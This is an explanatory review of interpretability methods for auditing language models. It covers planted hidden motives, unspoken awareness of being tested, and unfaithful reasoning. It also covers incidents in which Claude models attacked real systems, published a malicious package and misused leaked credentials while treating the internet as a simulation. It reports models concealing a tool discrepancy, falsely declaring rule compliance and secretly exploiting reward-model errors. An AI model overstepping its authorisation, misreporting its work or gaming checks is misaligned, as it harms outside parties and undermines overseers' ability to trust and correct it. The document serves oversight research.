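A better test needs facts that are in neither the text nor the verbaliser's memory. Li and colleagues taught a target model about fictional people with made-up foods, sports and countries, then gave it prompts that did not contain the answers. The verbalisers got every question wrong. In another version, the researchers used real attributes but shuffled them among the people, so that they no longer fitted the nationality each name suggested. The verbalisers' answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes more often than the ones the target had learned.

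In the reverse experiment, the verbaliser had learned about the fictional people and the target had not, so an accurate description of the target's knowledge would have contained none of the answers. The verbaliser still gave the "correct" answer 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the attribute and method, because it was reporting its own knowledge as if it were the target's.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on people with shuffled attributes, using oracles with broader training. The oracles had never been given the facts, and the target's prompt contained only a name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with 5% for copies without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. Although most answers were wrong, some information must therefore have come from the internal states.

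Broader training also helped the oracle identify information that other models did not reveal. One set of models gave hints about a word without ever writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. On another set of models, which followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%.

### A fact the oracle has learned not to report

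Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will inspect can backfire. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which each copy kept one word secret, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained oracles on the original model and on the secret-keeping copies. The results below are for copies that were trained only on the game and would give hints.

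| States used to train the oracle | Named the exact word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Training on a secret-keeping copy made oracles worse in general, but much worse at reporting the secret word that had been present throughout their own training. A probe could still recover that word from the oracle's internal states, so the oracle received the information but failed to report it, possibly because the word was present in every training example, whatever the question, and so never helped the oracle choose between answers. Every oracle did worse on copies trained to refuse all hints, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

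This failure is especially troublesome for real audits because a developer may have no version of its model from before an unwanted trait appeared, whereas Bersia and Gaintseva had an original model without the secret. An oracle trained on the affected model might then be least reliable about the trait it is supposed to find. If it did not report the trait, auditors could not tell whether the trait was absent or the oracle had missed it.

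### Finding a planted motive

The autoencoder study also tested whether descriptions help with a complete investigation. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive to please reward models, which score a model's replies during training. Researchers had first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and hide that it was doing so.

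An investigating agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the target and use various tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the target's odd habits came from exploiting known errors in reward models. With the autoencoder but no access to the target's training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, according to Anthropic. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward model bias.

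Because the truth is known here, these successes are better evidence than a description that merely sounds right, but they depended on help that an ordinary auditor would lack. The team read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier research had found a relevant feature there. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model included individual habits but not the motive behind them. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which included the fictional study, it did well without the autoencoder, and adding the autoencoder did not improve its results.

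The source of the successful descriptions is also uncertain. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so it had also indirectly learned about the fictional study. It may have supplied the explanation from its own knowledge, as other verbalisers did when describing fictional people. This matters little if an investigator only needs to find the motive, but it is a serious problem for the claim that the motive was active in the target's internal state when it added the chocolate.

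The J-lens gives shorter clues about the same kind of model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readouts of a model trained to please reward models, and that "secretly" and "trick" appeared in those of a model disposed to write malicious code. The words fit the planted traits, but the researchers already knew the traits when they interpreted the words. An investigator who didn't would have to work out that "reward" and "bias" referred to errors in a scoring system rather than, say, unfair pay.

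### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, so developers want to detect this evaluation awareness even when a model's text doesn't mention it. Anthropic looked for it in autoencoder descriptions, including during its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The team read the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each reply and flagged the reply if any of them indicated awareness. This flagged 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

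Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic generally lowered these rates, as expected if the rates reflected real awareness. But nobody knows what the model believed in any particular case. In a blackmail test, the method flagged fewer replies than the model's written remarks did, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model is aware.

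In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing labels. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about fictional models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to keep using the symbol but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of replies normally and in 94% when the system prompt announced an evaluation. When the system prompt said there was no evaluation, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of replies on every benchmark.

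The team then tested whether probes, the J-lens and an activation oracle could predict the symbol from the model's states before it appeared. They built all three on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. The table gives the AUROC at the position just before the model starts reasoning, where each method worked best overall.

| Prompts | Best probe | J-lens, Anthropic's word list | J-lens, extended word list | Activation oracle |
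|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No method did much better than guessing on Triggers, and none was reliable across all four sets. The J-lens scores depended heavily on which words the researchers counted. The median was barely above chance with Anthropic's list of words about evaluation, but rose to 0.72 with an extended list, scored by subtracting words about deployment. An auditor who had tried only Anthropic's list might have concluded that the J-lens scores contained almost no signal.

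Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of ten probes, 22 J-lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts, and the team needed the labels to identify the best ones. BBH is also a poor test because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians in the table would be 0.53, 0.52, 0.66 and 0.56.

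The oracle's training seems to have contributed little. The same readout from the model without that training had a median AUROC of 0.36, compared with 0.63 after it. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector ranks cases backwards, so reversing its scores would give about 0.64. The best of the 18 readouts without oracle training reached 0.58 even without reversal.

The best probe was trained with a different kind of label, another model's judgements of whether the original model's chains of thought showed awareness of a test. It therefore learned what awareness looks like when the model writes about it, and awareness may look different when the model doesn't. The symbol is a fairer standard for comparing the methods because it comes from the model's behaviour and not from any of the readouts.

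The symbol is still an imperfect standard. When the system prompt openly announced an evaluation, the model left out the symbol on 29% of EvalAwareBench prompts, so a missing symbol doesn't prove that the model was unaware, and some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may have been correct. The symbol also tended to appear on prompts where the original model remarked that a question looked like an exam (a correlation of 0.42), but not where it suspected that someone was testing its intentions (−0.09). A working detector of the second kind of suspicion, which matters more in a staged blackmail scenario, could therefore score badly against this standard.

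### Are planted traits like natural ones?

Planted traits may be easier to find than natural ones because training a model on a single secret can leave a trace in everything it does. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the secret word almost perfectly even in conversations unrelated to the game, perhaps because they detected differences between the altered copies of the model rather than the word itself. To reduce this problem, Karvonen and colleagues trained some of their secret-keeping models on a mixture containing 90% ordinary chat, but they acknowledge that real training changes a model in many more ways at once.

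The motive planted in Claude Haiku 3.5 also had a ready-made name, because the fictional study described it in words. A motive that developed from ordinary rewards might have no such name, and a verbaliser might not be able to express it.

Donnelly and colleagues' organism is closer to a natural case in one respect, because the original Qwen model already recognised tests and training only taught it to produce the symbol and not to state its suspicions. The modest AUROC scores on that organism are therefore a better guide than the successes with secret words to how these methods would perform on a model's own unspoken suspicions, even though the symbol is an uncertain label.

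## Comparing stated reasoning with internal states

A model can write several paragraphs of reasoning for an answer it has already reached. Readers can't tell this from the text alone, but researchers can compare the text with the model's internal states on the same problem. In the simplest comparison, they test whether a probe can predict the answer from those states before the reasoning begins.

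### Is the answer fixed before the reasoning starts?

For some questions, a probe can predict a model's final answer before the model writes out its reasoning. Experimenters gave Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model, four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether two questions were similar, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They trained linear probes on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, just before its chain of thought. At the best layer, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on every task except the logic one.

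The experimenters then used the probes' directions to steer the model away from correct answers. The harder they steered, the more often the model changed its answer. GPT-4 classified 69 of the steered responses about sport. In 34 of them, the stated facts were true but the answer didn't follow. For example, the model wrote that Wayne Rooney is a soccer player and that touchdowns belong to American football, then judged it plausible that Rooney had thrown a touchdown. In 31 others, the model invented a fact to support the new answer, for example that bicycle kicks are common in basketball.

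The model seems to have argued for a conclusion chosen in advance. However, steering may have changed what it recalled about sport, in which case the false facts were its real reasons. That explanation is somewhat implausible, because the model had to connect each player and action to the same sport, and it did so with many different sports. A stronger objection to the first interpretation is that the experimenters steered throughout the response, including while the model was giving its answer. The experiment shows that steering a model towards an answer can distort its written reasoning, but not that an answer formed before the reasoning normally does so.

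Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole chain of thought of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

1. A probe used the internal states up to that point.
2. A prompt cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
3. Another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, if any.

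Linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing, so the team used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's state and combines the states accordingly. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports that this probe averaged 88% accuracy across all positions on MMLU exam questions.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were far more accurate than the monitor early in the reasoning. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. To compare the two cases, the team measured how much faster the monitor's accuracy rose than the probe's. Suppose, as a simplified example, that over a chain of thought the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and the monitor's from 0.30 to 0.90. The gains are 0.15 and 0.60, and the difference of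 0.45 suggests that the monitor's gain came mostly from the text revealing an answer the model already had.

For R1, the measured gap was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.44 on MMLU and 0.23 on GPQA-Diamond, so a substantial gap remained even on hard questions. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning with a large gap "performative". Goodfire adds that the word doesn't imply deception, because training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, and the text only has to be useful to the model.

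When the team stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, they cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, they cut token use by 33% with no loss of accuracy.

### Sums that need working out

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found a different pattern in multi-step arithmetic. A typical problem states that A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and asks for A. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out B = 5 before concluding that A = 6. The team trained a separate probe for every layer, token position and variable. These are the best results for Qwen2.5-7B:

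| Value the probe had to find | Steps needed | Accuracy before the reasoning | Accuracy during the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in the problem above | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| A in the problem above | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| The answer to a longer problem | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |
| A value the answer didn't require | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |

The probes usually found a value a few tokens before the model wrote it. The last row suggests that the model didn't compute values it didn't need, or at least didn't store them in a form that a linear probe could read. In eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, probes also found the needed values only during the reasoning.

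Kudo and colleagues then patched in internal states from a run on a different problem. Patching states from the written reasoning could change the final answer to match the other problem, while patching states from the original question had little effect. Patching worked mainly in the equation the model was completing or the latest one containing a number it needed. This is good evidence that the answer depended on the written steps. But the researchers kept the text fixed during these tests, so they could not tell whether the model's earlier computations had shaped it.

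### Easy questions and first guesses

Task difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. Kudo and colleagues note that a model can answer questions about sport from factual knowledge, without a chain of thought, whereas their arithmetic problems require several steps. The probes on Gemma also did worst on the logic task, the closest of the four to arithmetic. R1 shows the same contrast between exam questions that mostly need recall and science questions that need reasoning.

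How much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on how difficult the question is for that model. On the same MMLU questions, smaller versions of R1 had worked out less of the answer before they began reasoning and relied more on the reasoning to reach it. In the lending example, comparing an income with a minimum is so simple that the model may decide before it writes anything. It might still need written steps to apply a policy with a dozen interacting conditions.

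A model may change its answer after a probe has read it early in the reasoning. If a well-calibrated probe gives "decline" a probability of 80%, one in five such cases will end differently, and the reasoning may determine which ones. In one example, R1 was asked what a line of Python code would print. The probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% as R1 worked through the choices. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, where the syntax differs, and both the text and the probe moved to option C. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer.

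Other answers did seem settled early. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, even though the probe's confidence was high from the start.

Signs of reconsidering, such as "wait" or "aha", appeared in 2.0% of the steps in these confident responses and 4.5% of the steps in the other responses. They therefore carry some information about the model's uncertainty, but they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

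A chain of thought can be accurate even if the model didn't need it to reach its answer. To check whether it is accurate, researchers have to compare the steps it describes with the steps the model took.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared stated reasoning with internal states in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they mapped how the active features affected one another and the answer. They then checked the map by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

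When Claude adds 36 and 59, the map contains two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other looks up the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model then combines the results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school. It said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The team also traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same parallel routes. The model does combine the 6 and the 9, as it said, but the map contains no step in which it carries a 1.

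Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while training on sums separately produced whatever internal method worked. The false explanation is harmless to someone checking whether 95 is correct, but it would mislead an engineer trying to predict the model's mistakes. The engineer would look for errors in carrying when the weak point might be the estimate. A test that only checks whether the explanation predicts other answers would have trouble detecting the mismatch, because the stated and actual methods give the same answer whenever both are correct.

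The team also confirmed that Claude uses the lookup feature outside plain sums. The same feature was active when Claude was citing volume 36 of a journal and predicted its year, which it could calculate from the year the journal began. Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

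A second trace shows how a hint can produce a false step. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product 4. According to the trace, it had obtained the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the team changed the user's suggested answer, the written calculation consistently ended at the new answer. But when the task required the square root of 0.64, Claude actually computed the root of 64, and it gave the correct result whatever the user suggested.

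Unlike a hint test, the trace shows that Claude derived the cosine from the answer, although its written reasoning presents the steps in the opposite order. An editing test might miss this. If a tester changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, Claude might well answer 3, which would show that the final answer depends on the written cosine but not where the original 0.8 came from.

In a third case, the user gave no answer and Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The trace showed no sign of a real calculation. This is weaker evidence than the backward reasoning, because the copy reproduces the original model imperfectly and could have missed a calculation.

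These traces also come from cases selected because the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and in the cosine example they had a clear guess about what they would find. Their method doesn't explain why attention moves particular information from one word to another, so it couldn't show why the model used the user's answer. An auditor investigating an unexpected decision would have a harder task.

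### Scoring the match automatically

Tracing answers one at a time is too slow for routine oversight. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, propose an automatic score. A language model lists the concepts that an explanation names, a test on the internal states decides whether each one mattered, and the score is the share that did:

faithfulness = named concepts that mattered / all named concepts

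The score penalises an explanation for giving false reasons but not for omitting real ones. If the lender's model rejects an application and its explanation lists income, payment history and postcode, but only income affected the decision, the score is 1/3. An explanation that listed only income would score 1, even if the postcode had also affected the decision.

The test for whether a concept mattered depends on the task. For two-step factual questions, the concept only has to be readable from the model's internal states. For example, when a model names the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, its explanation should mention Ingmar Bergman, and Bergman should be readable from the model's states. Among correct answers, 69% of explanations from the largest Gemma-2 model passed, compared with 48% from the smallest. Passing shows that the concept was present, but not that the answer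 depended on it. The readout may also have missed some names.

In text classification tasks, Bhan and colleagues removed increasing amounts of each concept from a model's internal states and measured how the probability of the answer changed. This is better evidence that the answer depends on the concept. Scores varied widely between tasks. For correct answers, Gemma-2 9B averaged 96% on news articles and 56% on legal documents.

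In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein used sparse autoencoders to break the internal states of two small Pythia models into features. They gave the models school mathematics problems, either alone or after three worked solutions. Copying features from the run with worked solutions into the run without them made the correct answer more likely in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but not reliably in the 70-million-parameter one.

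Their conclusion that a chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models is stronger than the experiment supports. The experiment used the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning of its own, and never compared a written step with an internal one. Randomly chosen features also often helped more than those that differed most between the two runs, so the method did not match particular features to particular steps.

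### A direction for admitting influences

If faithful and unfaithful reasoning look different inside a model, developers might be able to steer the model towards faithful reasoning. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti et al., 2026) reports that steering corrected up to 46% of unfaithful chains of thought, with side effects below 5%.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how widely steering works. They gave three models hints that pointed to wrong answers and steered the models towards mentioning the hints. Only the largest, Gemma-3 12B, improved reliably. When the hint was a professor's opinion on MMLU questions, steering raised the share of its responses that mentioned the hint from 62% to 89%. It chose the hinted answer about as often as before, but the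 share of those choices made without mentioning the hint fell from 31% to 5%. Across four kinds of hint on the harder GPQA questions, that share fell only from 48% to 42%.

These figures also reflect cases in which steering removed a mention of the hint. Suppose 50 of 100 chains of thought mention a hint. If steering adds a mention to 23 of the other 50, the correction rate is 46%. But if it also removes the mention from 10 of the first 50, the share of all chains that mention the hint rises by only 13 percentage points.

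For Gemma-3 12B, a direction built from one kind of hint worked about as well on other kinds. A direction built from a general resolution to consider the hints in the problem, without naming a particular one, also worked about as well. This is encouraging for developers who can't list every influence in advance, although all the tests used planted hints. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a model can mention a hint without being faithful. Their tests included questions where the hint hadn't changed the answer, and a steered model that cited the hint there could be giving a false reason.

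Bhan and colleagues also tried steering, and it made 8% to 11% of unfaithful explanations pass their test. Steering away from a direction associated with made-up facts worked almost as well, so the improvement may have little to do with faithfulness specifically.

### Giving in to the majority

In all these studies the model gives reasons for its own answer, but a model working in a group may adopt an answer because the others gave it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested what remains in a model's internal states when it gives in to the group. In their example, a model completes a sentence about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Three scripted participants then say "Rome", and the model has to answer again. Nobody mentions Spain, so if "Spain" appears in the model's J-lens readout as it says "Rome", the model has still worked out the first step towards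 "Madrid".

Ni and Zou chose a range of layers for each model before running the main tests. They counted how often the unstated name was among the top 100 words in those layers and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated name. If "Spain" made the list at seven of eight layers and the unrelated country at none, the score would be 7/8, or about 0.88. They also repeated the test with the model's first answer hidden from it. The scores below are for models that gave in:

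| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When the first answer was hidden, all four models still represented the original name, so they must have been able to work it out from the question. But the models that gave in to the majority also represented the name behind its answer, such as Italy, more often than an unrelated name. Ni and Zou therefore don't claim that a model privately believes its first answer.

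The signal would be easy to miss in practice. Counting only the top ten words lowered the score with the first answer visible to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models. A low score also doesn't show that the others persuaded the model, because the score can fall when a model is only following instructions. In a separate check, a coordinator told the models which name to state regardless of what they believed. The models complied almost every time, and the score fell to between 0 and 0.04 in three of the four.

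Ni and Zou also added the original name's direction to the internal states of models that had given in. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated name. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, but that difference is less certain. The edit had no effect on Gemma or Llama. So the original name could affect the answer in Qwen3.5-4B, while in Gemma it could be read from the internal states but there was no evidence that it could affect the answer.

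If a lender had several models discuss each application, their final agreement might therefore overstate how much their internal states agreed. Replacing their stated votes with readouts of those states would not necessarily improve the decision. Ni and Zou let copies of each of four models debate freely. After one round, the most common stated answer was correct 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Votes taken from the J-lens were correct 69% to 79% of the time, and were no more accurate than the stated votes for any of the models.

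## Safety audits and incident investigations at AI developers

When a developer checks a model before release, or investigates something it has done, the chain of thought is usually the first evidence anyone reads, but it is becoming less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so an overseer can detect or predict less of the model's behaviour by reading it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning. As models write down less of their reasoning, developers have to learn more from internal states or from experiments on the models' behaviour.

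### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, such as Russian, Korean and Arabic. During the pre-release audit, Anthropic ran natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal states in sentences, on some of these conversations. In one, the user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions presented the user as a native Russian speaker even for internal states before the word "vodka".

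The team replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and still got a reply in Russian, so the switch to Russian did not depend on that word. Across five conversations, each with a different language, the verbaliser's descriptions kept referring to the language the model was about to use and almost never to other foreign languages, so it is unlikely that the verbaliser was guessing. The most useful check was a search of the training data, which did not rely on the model's internal states. The team suspected a fault in the data and found English translations of foreign prompts paired with replies still in the original language. This finding holds whether or not the descriptions were accurate. Only retraining the model without these examples would prove that they caused the switching, but they gave the developer a specific fault to repair.

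A second case looked more like dishonesty. A user asked for a calculation whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the auditors had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions asked for accurate reports. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A map of the model's features, like the one that traced how Claude adds, supported this by showing that the model's earlier result influenced the answer more than the tool's output did. The map included features for both endings, 91 and 92, so the model had not simply misread the output.

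The map is weaker evidence about motive. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. From these descriptions alone, the team concludes that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to hide it. The later audit of Claude Mythos Preview leaves motive similarly uncertain. The model used a macro in its code, which the instructions forbade, then added a line declaring that it had used none. The false declaration is visible in the code. The autoencoder's description added that the model meant to mislead whoever graded the task, but any reader, including a verbaliser, might infer that motive from the code.

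The auditors also looked for unspoken suspicion of being tested. One staged scenario tests whether Claude will blackmail Kyle, an engineer who is about to replace it, after it learns that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but one description contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The method flagged suspicion in more than 5% of replies for ten of 16 sets of test prompts, and for seven of those ten the model's text showed no awareness of being tested. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests.

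To test these flags, the team tried to raise and lower the model's suspicion by steering. They derived the steering direction from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a similar one that did not. On all six sets of prompts, steering towards awareness produced more flags and steering away from it produced fewer, which is good evidence that the flags respond to the model's internal representation of being tested. But steering adds that representation to the same states the verbaliser reads, so the experiment can't show that suspicion explains why the model left Kyle alone.

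### J-lens readings in safety tests

Anthropic's J-lens paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports readouts from alignment tests such as the blackmail scenario. The words "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the readouts even when the model's output did not express them. In some cases "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, which suggests that the model recognised the test. Ablating these signs of recognition could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before.

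Unlike the steering experiment, the ablation checks whether recognising the test affected what the model did. If the behaviour changes, "fake" was probably more than a passing comment on an implausible story, although general damage to the model could also explain the change. The result also doesn't establish how the model would behave in a real office, because the ablated model is still reading a contrived story and has lost one of its normal reactions to it.

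In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, and the readout identified them as a prompt injection, which is text planted to give a model instructions its user never wrote. An operator could use this readout as an alarm without knowing whether it affected the model's reply. The alarm's reliability would depend on how often the same words appear for harmless pages, including pages that merely discuss prompt injections, and one example isn't enough to measure that. For now, this use fits the outside review's verdict that the J-lens is better at suggesting hypotheses than confirming them.

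The researchers also used the J-lens account to design a form of training. They taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readouts of those conversations, and ablating them largely reversed the improvement, so the representations seem to have affected behaviour. However, this training may complicate later audits, because once a developer has trained a model to talk about honesty, finding "honest" in a readout is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in situations the training did not cover.

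### Attacks on real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In their reasoning, the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation, so the company concluded that they had believed the real targets were part of the exercise.

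Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a fuller assessment in September. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its chain of thought, the model treated what it found as part of a simulation for 72% of its actions, did not address whether it was real for 27%, and clearly recognised signs of the real internet for 1%. When investigators showed the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something in the long session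 had biased its interpretation.

The team also paused the session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published, it did so in almost none. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the team asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Answering a question may lead a model to conclusions it had not reached while acting, so these answers are uncertain evidence about its earlier states. But they contradicted one another, so they can't all have been accurate.

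### Replaying the scene with one fact changed

The investigators repeatedly went back to a point in the record, edited what the model had just seen or written, and let it continue, to find out what drove the attacks. They did this for Mythos 5 and for an unnamed research model of similar ability. The research model's assigned target had shut down partway through the task. After long tests, the model decided that the internet was a replica and broke into unrelated companies' systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

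| Point in the session | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI plan | None | Acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays |
| | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | Signs that it was simulated | About 45% |
| Research model, on seeing the company's name | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| | Company's details made to look fake | Stopped in 0% |
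| | Reasoning opened with a statement that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |
| | Reasoning opened with a statement that it was simulated | Stopped in 0% |

Mythos 5 noticed the signs of a real internet in the team's first edit. They raised the share of replays in which its reasoning mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. The team then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. After that, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it searched for a simulated way to do so. The results fit a model that continues as long as any chance of a simulation remains. A model that held back whenever it suspected real harm would have attacked less after the first edit, while one indifferent to real harm would have ignored the second.

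For the research model, the last two edits changed its written reasoning but not the evidence it saw, so they are strong evidence that its conclusion about the simulation affected its actions. But that conclusion was biased. While it was testing the internet, the model counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy counted 66%. Other replays suggest that the bias came from pressure to finish the task. When all the evidence was clearly real, the model attacked nothing but always looked for another simulated target. When the instructions let it give up without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target dead. A chain of thought can therefore state a conclusion that helped cause an action but leave out why the model reached it.

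In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was more open about its reasons. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its stated assumption therefore appears to have been one of its actual reasons, though acting on it was reckless.

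Replays have their own weaknesses. They start partway through a session, so the earlier misconduct may itself lead the model to continue. A reminder of which targets were permitted stopped Mythos 5 at once in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Longer replays may have been unrealistic because another Claude model had to invent the results of each command. Replays also test only the facts that investigators think to change.

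### What the internal states added

Anthropic also applied two readouts to the Mythos 5 session. The template lens found words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the reasoning referred to a simulation. For example, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the description stated that a real one had loaded.

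The first difference is small, since the control rate alone would account for about 70% of the positions found. The second result may reflect the verbaliser's own judgement, because the verbaliser began as a copy of Mythos 5 and separate copies of that model judged most of this evidence to be real.

The descriptions also attributed motives. In 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers that denied harm (4%), they consistently described Mythos 5 as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that they may only summarise the text, because the model was in fact writing a justification. For the research model, the same signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it would not attack real targets and then carried on. It did not reliably appear in answers where the model stopped. If those were the 15 remaining answers, a signal this frequent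 would be absent from all 15 about half the time by chance.

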